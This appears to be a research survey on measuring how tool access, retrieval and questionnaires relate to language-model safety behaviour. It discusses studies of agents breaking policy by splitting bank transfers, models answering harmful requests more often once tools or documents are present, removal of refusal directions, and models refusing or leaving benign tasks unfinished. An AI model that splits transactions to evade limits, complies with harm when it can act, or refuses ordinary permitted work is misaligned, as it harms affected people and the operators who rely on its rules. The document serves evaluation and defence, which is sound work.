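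Command-R-7B has the best figures partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called one on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

A larger difficulty is that the prompts change along with the tools. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the matching tool prompts name particular ones, so Gupta and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the divergence to tool access alone. Asking a model to use a named tool may make it less likely to refuse, even if the request is equally dangerous.

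Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested models on identically worded requests with and without tools. Their simulated bank allows at most $1,000 per transfer and forbids splitting a larger sum. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 answered that this was over the limit when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had a transfer tool. Llama 3.1 70B never gave rule-breaking advice in text, but with tools it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary cases, and in 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. The abstract describes both tested models as perfectly compliant in text, but Mistral 7B broke the rules in text in up to 18% of cases. Both models are old, and the only task was moving money.

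Yu and colleagues also separate attempted violations from completed ones, by blocking forbidden transfers in half the tool runs and allowing them in the rest. On requests that needed arithmetic, they report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, and conclude that measuring only outcomes misses much of the risk. The principle is right, but the 41% figure may not support it. It is exactly half of 82%, which is what they would get if the model attempted violations equally often in both halves and they divided the completed violations by all 100 runs. A tester who reports both rates should give each its own denominator.

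### Finding the change that lowers refusals

Connecting tools usually changes several things at once. The system prompt describes an agent, tool descriptions appear in the context, and the user expects an action. In a study from KU Leuven, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added these one at a time, using the harmful requests from *AgentHarm* and eight open-weight models:

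- In plain conversation, the system prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model has to answer in prose.
- With agentic framing, the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should act through tools, but there are no tools.
- With tools visible, the context also contains the tool descriptions, but the model still has to answer in prose.
- With an instruction to act, the model has to carry out the request by calling the tools.

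Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, averaged over three wordings of the final instruction.

| Model | Conversation | Agentic framing | Tools visible | Instruction to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 96 | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 97 | 73 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 99 | 74 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 97 | 64 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 81 | 54 | 45 |
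| Gemma-4-31B | 95 | 92 | 79 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 98 | 83 | 79 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94 | 94 | 85 | 78 |

Calling the model an agent made little difference. Refusals fell once the tools were visible and fell again when the model was told to act. In conversation, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused 94% of requests, so they would look equally safe. By the last step, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% and Gemma-4-12B refused 78%.

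In the condition with visible tools, the system prompt's instruction to act through tools conflicted with the final instruction to respond in prose. The researchers therefore repeated this step without the instruction to act through tools. Refusals still fell in all eight models, but by less. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell to 55% instead of 40%.

The scoring also differs between conditions. A judge model decided whether prose answers were refusals, while software checked the tool conditions for calls to the functions that the harmful task needs. A model that tried to comply but called the wrong function could therefore be counted as refusing, which would make the fall in refusals look smaller than it was. Chat replies could make the fall look larger, because a model without an email tool may say it can't send email simply because it lacks the ability. The researchers counted such a reply as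 a refusal only if the model also objected to the request. This rule is harder to apply to the Llama models, which often refuse without giving a reason.

By the same count, the models also refused between 23% and 61% of the benign counterparts in plain conversation, with gpt-oss-20b refusing the most. Some of the chat refusals of harmful requests may therefore reflect a general reluctance rather than recognition of harm. If adding tools reduces refusals of harmful and benign requests equally, the model has become more willing to comply in general. It has become worse at telling the two apart if only refusals of harmful requests fall.

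The shop could use the same design with 100 improper refund requests, each paired with a proper one that differs only in the detail that decides the case, such as the delivery date. Running all 200 requests in the four conditions takes 800 runs, before any repetition. The policy should appear in every condition, so that the plain conversation doesn't also test whether the model can guess the rules.

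### What the internal signals show

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can ask whether it fails to register harm when tools are present, or registers the harm and acts anyway. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced a simple way to look for refusal in them. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for benign ones, and subtract:

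$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

The result is a refusal direction, and the further a request's activations lie along it, the stronger the refusal signal. In the original work, removing the direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

Rodríguez and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to obtain a score for harm. They then measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction found in conversation still reached 0.76 to 0.91 on prompts with tools, so information about harm was still present in those prompts' representations.

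The researchers found that all eight models had a higher threshold for refusal with tools, meaning that a request had to appear more harmful before a model refused it. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, for example, a model might refuse anything above 2 in conversation but only requests above 6 when it can act. It would then refuse a request scoring 4 in chat but carry it out with tools, although its reading of the harm was the same. The difference in thresholds was largest for requests that the models read as least harmful. This interpretation assumes that a given score means the same in both formats, which is hard to guarantee when tools shift the activations in many directions at once.

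The format of the tool descriptions may be part of the cause. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. They then rewrote the tools' schemas as plain text, keeping the names and meanings but removing the brackets, types and nesting. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the refusal signal separated harmful from benign requests at 0.93 in chat, 0.74 with schemas and 0.89 with plain text. A chat prompt padded to the same length stayed at 0.92, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate schemas with taking action.

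They turned this into a safeguard that shows the model the plain-text descriptions and asks whether the request is safe before giving it the real tools. On *AgentHarm*, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate across four models from 24% to 71%, while the same check with ordinary schemas raised it to 45%. But GPT-5.4-mini refused more often with the schemas (66%) than with plain text (57%), so the explanation may not hold for every model.

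Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weakened refusal signal caused the unsafe calls by restoring it. In four of their five models, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. They reset the signal in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run. This reversed 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen3-14B, 20% in Mistral-7B, 34% in Command-R-7B and 13% in Llama-3.1-70B. The figure was much higher in Gemma-3-27B, at 90%, but that model had made few unsafe calls.

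Most of the reversed runs contained no tool call, and 80% to 96% of the calls that remained were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how carefully it acts. Removing the direction from Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B made them refuse more, so the signal isn't a clean measure of refusal in every model. Other signals may be involved, or the same one may matter at other layers and words.

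### How far the findings reach

All this internal evidence comes from open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger and usually reason before they act. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides some evidence about them, using eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous, such as acid in the beaker that is about to receive bleach. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated robot arm.

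The whole increase came from three open-weight models, for which it averaged 65 points. The combined change for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 was −1 point, with a 95% interval from −13 to +8. A gap between words and actions is therefore not inevitable, but the interval is consistent with a modest increase, and noticing a hazard in an innocent task is different from refusing a malicious one. The two GPT models also left 19% to 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished, so some of their safety may be general caution.

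*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gives reason for caution about the good results. It recorded no refusals, even of openly harmful instructions, when models including GPT-6 Sol controlled a robot arm through a coding agent. The study had no chat condition, so it can't show that the models would have refused the same requests in words.

A test that scores only a model's first tool call can also miss later refusals. Gupta and colleagues scored the calls that a model proposed but did not execute them, so the model had no later chance to stop. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found that commercial systems sometimes complied at the first step but refused partway through. Their refusal rates were markedly higher over whole runs than at the first step.

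Most comparisons also put the harmful request at the start of the conversation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed 400 threats after different numbers of ordinary tool tasks and found that agents were least safe when the threat came first. Across seven models, safety improved by 9% to 52% as the number of earlier tasks grew. A shop's AI assistant that starts a new context for each customer is therefore always in the riskier position, while one that serves many customers in a single context may be safer than a short test suggests.

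### Training on written refusals

Training a model to refuse in words may not change its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this with the seven models that could fetch web pages. Before any extra training, 34% of the models' calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn, so what the models wrote was already only loosely connected to the calls they made.

They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call, and the later test used different harmful behaviours. Tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. These three models still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of benign requests, so the training had not simply damaged their ability to use the tool.

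In these three models, training on words alone changed the actions. This is direct evidence against the idea that text and tool calls are entirely separate, which Cartagena and Teixeira's results might suggest. They proposed that a model produces words and selects tools through partly independent processes, and that safety training mostly affects the words. The processes may well still be partly independent.

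The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched the page for only 81% of benign requests. Qwen2.5-7B began repeating fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for benign requests. Each model had one training run with one recipe, so different settings might have changed which models succeeded. The tool could only read pages, and a page can itself weaken a model's refusals after the call. The experiment does not show whether the training would have stopped a model from making a payment or deleting a record. A developer who tries this training should test harmful and benign calls before and after it, with the tools that the product uses.

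## Measuring how retrieved documents change behaviour

The text that a read-only tool fetches can change what the model does next, even though the tool itself can't take actions such as issuing a refund. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how to get her money back for a kettle she broke herself. The assistant declines when it has no documents, but explains how to fake damage in transit when a search tool is connected.

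The search may have changed the model's behaviour for several reasons. It may have found a forum post that describes the trick. It may have found only the shop's advice to staff on spotting false claims, which was harmless but on the same subject. Several pages of any text might weaken the effect of safety training, which mostly uses short conversations. Or searching may have led the model to treat the request as research. The shop could delete the forum post, but that would fix only the first problem.

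### Less safe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models with and without retrieval. For each question, a keyword search fetched the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia. One prompt told the model to use only its own knowledge, and the main retrieval prompt told it to use only the documents. A judge model, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval.

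In 94.7% of cases, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

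Harmful documents had a strong effect but were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers was $0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% = 9.2\%$, and safe documents accounted for 82% of those answers. Replacing every harmful document with a safe one would therefore have lowered the rate only to about 8%.

In one case, a model turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on escaping a pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that relevant documents make a topic seem acceptable, and that safety training doesn't prepare models for summarising sources.

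The last two columns of the table don't isolate the effect of harmful documents, because the questions also differ between them. Most of the harmful documents concerned malware, a subject on which Llama-3-8B was already relatively weak. The researchers also didn't pair harmful questions with irrelevant documents, so they couldn't separate the effect of the documents' subject from that of the added length or the new instruction.

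### No retrieval, Wikipedia and the open web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested systems that decide whether to search. They ran four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, each with no retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the open web. Two sets of prompts tested for social bias, and two tested how the systems responded to harmful requests. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer or less biased ones. The table gives some results for one of the agents with web access.

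| Model and measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, harmful tasks refused | 75% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini, safety score on those tasks | 4.59 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, bias score | 4.28 | 3.54 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful tasks refused | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety score on those tasks | 4.71 | 4.29 | 4.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bias score | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.05 |

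Letting models retrieve from Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate in all 20 combinations of model and prompt set. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web lowered it further in 12, raised it in seven and made no difference in one. Adding retrieval therefore affected refusals more consistently than extending it from Wikipedia to the open web.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied how Llama-3.2-3B retrieved documents. Retrieving a single document reduced safety, and retrieving ten at each of four steps reduced it only slightly more. Tuning the search queries raised the share of relevant documents found from 17% to 50% but did not restore safety. They conclude that the decline is "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

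This experiment supports only the conclusion that, for one small model, extra documents and better searching added little to the effect of the first document. It doesn't show whether the content of that document mattered, because every version searched for material related to the request and none supplied unrelated documents. The researchers also measured search accuracy on a set of factual claims instead of the harmful prompts.

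### Changing what the documents contain

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used preselected documents instead of a search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, and the study used 346 of them in four conditions: no documents, a document with at least part of the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents on subjects such as birds. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each tested model answered correctly.

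| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

These figures contradict the broad form of the earlier conclusion. Qwen-2.5-7B had documents in context every time, but its rate ranged from 2.3% to 82.9% depending on what the documents contained.

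The comparison between on-topic documents and none is harder to interpret. Qwen's rate rose by only 1.4 points, which could suggest that related documents hardly matter. But the change from no documents to an answer-bearing one can be split into steps, where $a$ is the share of correct answers:

$$a_{\text{answer}} - a_{\text{none}} = (a_{\text{random}} - a_{\text{none}}) + (a_{\text{topic}} - a_{\text{random}}) + (a_{\text{answer}} - a_{\text{topic}})$$

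For Qwen, this is $67.0 = -13.6 + 15.0 + 65.6$. Random documents lowered the rate by 13.6 points, replacing them with on-topic documents raised it by 15.0, and including the answer added another 65.6. The first two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net gain of 1.4 points. In all five models, on-topic documents produced more correct answers than random ones, by 4 to 18 points.

The low rate with random documents probably comes from the prompt. In every condition with documents, the prompt required the model to answer using only those documents. A model that follows this instruction can't answer a question about explosives from an article about birds, even if it would otherwise answer.

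The random condition also doesn't cleanly test the effect of length. In the example record that Indira Saravanan and Fraser publish, the on-topic documents total about 33,900 characters and the random ones about 8,300. One of the three random documents is 32 characters long. The answer-bearing condition always has one document, while the on-topic condition usually has three.

### Why the studies disagree

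Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and graded each page from opposing the request to directly enabling it. They scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Three of these models also appear in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

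| Model | No page | Opposing page | Unrelated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.78 |

Pages that argued against the request made Qwen more harmful but had no statistically reliable effect on Gemma or Llama. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports the same pattern when judge models score harm instead of correctness. With on-topic documents, Qwen's harm rate stayed clearly above its rate without documents, while Gemma's and Llama's returned to about their own no-document rates or lower. Nawal and colleagues report an average increase of 0.45 points from opposing pages across eight models, but the average is about 0.7 for the four Qwen models and 0.2 for the other four.

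The harmful details often did not come from the page. In two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the affected answers did not appear in the opposing page. The wording was usually closer to the same model's answers without the page, after the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse, than to the page itself. This supports An and colleagues' suggestion that related text can lead a model to give information it would otherwise withhold.

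Nawal and colleagues also tested length more directly. They measured the probability that Qwen-2.5-7B would begin its reply with a word typical of a refusal. It was 83% with no page, 18% with an opposing page and 77% with an unrelated page of the same length, so length explained little of the drop. The size of the drop is probably exaggerated, because they chose requests on which an opposing page had already made the answer more harmful. (They report 50 such requests per model, but elsewhere count only 26 in the pool of 100 from which this model's requests came.)

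Differences in retrieval and scoring account for more of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues let their agents search, and did not sort the retrieved pages by whether they contained the answer. Some of the decline they measured could therefore come from pages that did, as in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Their scoring also rewards tone. On one set of harmful tasks, a refusal with an ethical reason gets the top score of 5, while a bare "I can't help with that" gets 4, so a model that still refuses but stops giving its reasons loses a point without doing any harm.

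Their bias questions raise a similar problem. They shortened questions from an established benchmark into forms such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An agent that looks up employment statistics and reports them accurately may score as more biased than a model that declines to answer.

### Separating the search from the documents

When a model chooses its own searches, the tester can't tell from the final answer whether the search or the documents changed its behaviour. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 313 harmful instructions with and without retrieval. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14% of them without retrieval, 51% when the harness always searched for the user's exact words, and 27% when the model decided whether to search. Qwen-2.5-14B's rate rose from 9% to 17% with forced retrieval but was 8% when the model could choose.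 Forced retrieval can therefore overstate the risk from a system that often answers without searching.

Harmful answers were more common after harmful search queries, but the queries may not have caused them, since a model already willing to help with a harmful request may write both. Zhan and colleagues got better evidence by blocking parts of the process. Their version of Qwen-2.5-7B, which they had trained to answer questions well, gave harmful answers 36% of the time. Removing unsafe documents from its search results lowered this only to 35%, and blocking unsafe queries lowered it only to 31%.

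Nawal and colleagues gave eight models the same page in different ways. The average harm score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with the page pasted into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the page after receiving the harmful request. The page itself accounted for 0.67 points of the increase, and fetching it added 0.19. When the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in a later turn, the score was 2.44, about the same as with pasted text. This suggests that fetching a page for a harmful request makes a later refusal less likely.

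The added effect of fetching the page is less certain than the effect of the page itself, since the fetched page scored higher than the pasted one in only five of the eight models. The fetching condition also changed the system prompt by adding an instruction to call the tool and use the result to answer. Rodríguez and colleagues found that merely showing a model its tools can reduce refusals, so a retrieval study needs a condition in which the search tool is connected but the model receives no documents.

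### Unwilling or unable to answer

In the table from An and colleagues, Gemma-7B looks safer with documents than without, largely because it has difficulty using them. When given harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers, it got only 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, often on the grounds that the passages had no relevant information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 77.8% right and refused 3.8%.

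*RAG-Safety-Bench* includes the same kind of check. All five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when given a document containing the answer, so they could generally find answers in the documents.

A refusal due to missing information offers little protection, because the model may answer once the right document is added to the collection. Phi-4 refused one question about causing deaths because it was harmful, but when given random documents, it replied only that they didn't contain the information. Counting refusals would make these replies look equally safe. If a shop's assistant says only that the help pages don't explain how to fake damage, it may well explain how after someone adds a forum post that describes a method.

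The wording of a refusal doesn't always show why the model refused. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a judge model sort refusals by reason, and it agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements concerned replies that the reviewers did not consider refusals. A typical one said that the information was missing and then answered anyway. Other replies said both that the documents lacked the answer and that the request was unethical, so testers should allow a label for both reasons.

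A model may still answer a question after its search finds nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returns an explanation when it finds no answer. With this tool, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined unanswerable questions far more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered from memory, but the instruction to abstain worked better for them when it was in the system prompt. The study did not test harmful requests, but its results suggest that newer models may respond to a failed search differently from the small models used in most safety studies.

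### How far judge models disagree

Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three judge models flagged it. They measured agreement between pairs of judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and just under 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the other two. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge flagged.

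| Subject | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The overall rates are fairly close, but ShieldGemma would be a poor judge for the shop's test of refund fraud because it almost never flagged fraud. The four policies it applied covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content.

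Correctness doesn't measure harm. Some correct answers only described historical events, while others gave harmful methods with a note that they were for educational purposes, and the judges didn't flag these. The differences between conditions were broadly similar whichever judge scored the answers, so a comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than any single harm rate. Testers should still check a sample from each condition by hand, because documents can change the style of the answers and therefore which mistakes the judge makes.

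### Evidence from larger and newer models

The effects were usually smaller in commercial models. Nawal and colleagues found that opposing pages raised harm scores by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, compared with 0.39 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the effect was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, refused 91% of one set of harmful tasks without retrieval and 70% when retrieving from Wikipedia.

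There is little direct evidence on how retrieved documents change the way the leading models of late 2026 respond to harmful requests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them their questions would have breached the providers' terms of service.

Newer models still change their answers to ordinary questions in response to search results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) looked at questions that models had answered correctly without tools and for which the search results contained a competing answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 switched to the competing answer in 33% to 40% of these cases. Each model had only one run per question, and giving a wrong answer is different from helping with a harmful request. But the result is a reason not to assume that stronger models ignore what they retrieve.

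### The conditions a retrieval study needs

The following conditions separate the causes. The documents in the third, fourth and fifth rows should have the same total length, and the tester should paste them in without a search tool.

| Condition | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No documents and no tool | – | Starting point |
| Search tool connected, but it returns nothing | No documents and no tool | The tool, its instructions and an empty search |
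| Unrelated documents | No documents and no tool | Added text |
| On-topic documents without the answer | Unrelated documents | Relevance |
| Answer-bearing document, padded with on-topic text | On-topic documents without the answer | Access to the answer |
| The model's own search, with every result saved | The same results pasted in without the tool | The search process |

Every prompt should allow the model to use both its own knowledge and any documents provided. If only the prompts with documents tell the model to rely on them alone, the tester will mistake following that instruction for refusing to help with harm. Each harmful question also needs a harmless counterpart to show whether the model can use the documents at all.

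There are seven conditions, counting the run with pasted search results. For the shop, 100 dishonest and 100 honest requests would take 1,400 runs before any repetition. If that is too many, the tester can drop the three conditions that involve a search tool and run the other four, which takes 800 runs. The results would then cover the effect of documents in the context, but not the behaviour of a system that searches for itself.

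## Giving questionnaires to systems that act

Running hundreds of tests is slow, while a questionnaire takes minutes. The shop could ask its assistant to rate statements such as "I follow the refund policy even when a customer is upset" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers have given language models many such questionnaires, most of them written for people. These self-reports help the shop only if they predict which refunds the assistant will issue.

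### Machine psychology

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme of behavioural experiments to identify the constructs behind a language model's behaviour. Each experiment starts from the hypothesis that a model with construct X should do Y and a model without it should do Z. Controls then have to rule out other reasons for doing Y. A model that fails to do Y may still have X, since performance can fall short of competence.

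Hagendorff and colleagues trust such experiments more than self-reports. A model's answers about its personality or morality change with the prompt, so they advise treating the answers as a property of the model under a particular system prompt. They also expect psychology's methods to become more valuable as models grow more powerful and more involved in real-world work. Tools and images let researchers adapt more human experiments.

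### What makes a questionnaire valid

A questionnaire has to be reliable, which means that it gives consistent scores. Psychologists often check whether the items for one trait rise and fall together, using Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total score. Alpha is close to 1 when the items are strongly correlated and close to 0 when they are uncorrelated.

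Answers to the questionnaire also need to have the same structure in every group that takes it. If the items about sociability correlate in people but not in models, a "sociability" score means different things in the two groups.

Finally, the scores have to predict behaviour. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. Noise in either measure lowers the highest correlation they can expect to see:

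$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability of the questionnaire} \times \text{reliability of the behavioural measure}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, for example, even a perfect underlying link would appear as a correlation of about 0.62.

A correlation across models shows whether the models that describe themselves as most cautious also act most cautiously, which is what a shop needs to know when choosing between models. A shop that wants to know when its assistant will fail needs a correlation across situations or settings within one model, which shows whether the model's behaviour changes along with its answers.

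A questionnaire can be highly reliable and still predict almost nothing about behaviour, as Contreras (2026) found in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, rather than borrowing human traits. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five traits, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same traits.

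Across models, the average correlation between the self-reports and these ratings was 0.09, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Human raters and judge models largely agreed about which models were guarded, but self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and even that was compatible with zero. When Contreras replaced statements to rate with scenarios to choose between, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one.

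The choice of rater can make a questionnaire scale look more valid than it is. Self-reported responsiveness, which covers being adaptable and engaged, had a correlation of 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A tester who used only judge models' ratings might have concluded that the scale was valid.

### Coherent profiles and inconsistent behaviour

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard set of broad human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' Big Five scores, and their scores on a questionnaire about self-control, with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology:

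- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- In an implicit association test, the model pairs terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". The score shows how far the pairings favour one group.
- In an honesty task, the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. The researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy, and the two ratings with each other.
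- In a sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score shows whether it switches.

On the questionnaires, models trained to follow instructions had more stable profiles than the same models before that training, with 40% less variability in their Big Five scores. Their traits also related to one another much as traits do in people.

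The models' self-reported traits were a poor guide to their behaviour on the tasks. Human studies predict a direction for each link between a trait and a task, such as more risk-taking with higher extraversion. In 12 instruction-trained models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Chance alone should make about 5% of links significant, so the self-reports may not have been entirely unrelated to behaviour. The largest Qwen model, however, had 82% of its links in the human direction.

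Han and colleagues also told models to adopt a personality. Telling them to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. A shop that tells its assistant to be "careful" and then checks with a questionnaire could therefore see different answers without any change in how the assistant handles refunds.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

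Several of the same researchers later questioned whether this was a fair test. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions only weakly, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20. The earlier study also gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, so a model did not have its answers in context when it acted. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using 11 models and versions of the same four tasks.

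One study compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the action, what they think others expect, and how much control they think they have. Intention then predicts the action, with a correlation of about 0.47 in people. Items based on this theory are about a particular action in a particular setting, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a Big Five item might be about whether the model is cautious.

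Each questionnaire concerned one of two opposing policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The researchers combined the two policies with three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), three random seeds and three system prompts, giving 54 runs per model and task. They calculated the correlations separately for each model. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with the questionnaire answers.

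When the questionnaire and task shared a conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was 0.40 on the three tasks where behaviour is mostly deliberate: the card game, honesty and sycophancy. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five trait for each task reached a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07.

Separating the conversations affected the four tasks very differently. The first two columns of figures in the table show the correlation between answers to the specific questions and behaviour. The last column shows how closely behaviour in the shared conversation matched behaviour in the separate one.

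| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link between questionnaire answers and behaviour persisted for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy, and in the card game it was weak from the start. On the implicit association test the link was strong but reversed, with models showing more stereotyped associations in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. The answers would still mislead a tester who took them at face value.

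Individual models also differed widely from the averages. In a shared conversation, the correlation over all four tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate.

### Priming or a stable disposition

A stable disposition is a tendency that a model brings to each new conversation, whereas priming is an effect of something already in the context. If the shop asks its assistant whether it intends to check the policy before every refund, and the assistant answers yes, that exchange is in context when the next customer's request arrives and can work like an instruction. The assistant may then check the policy because of the questionnaire, which would appear to predict behaviour that it caused.

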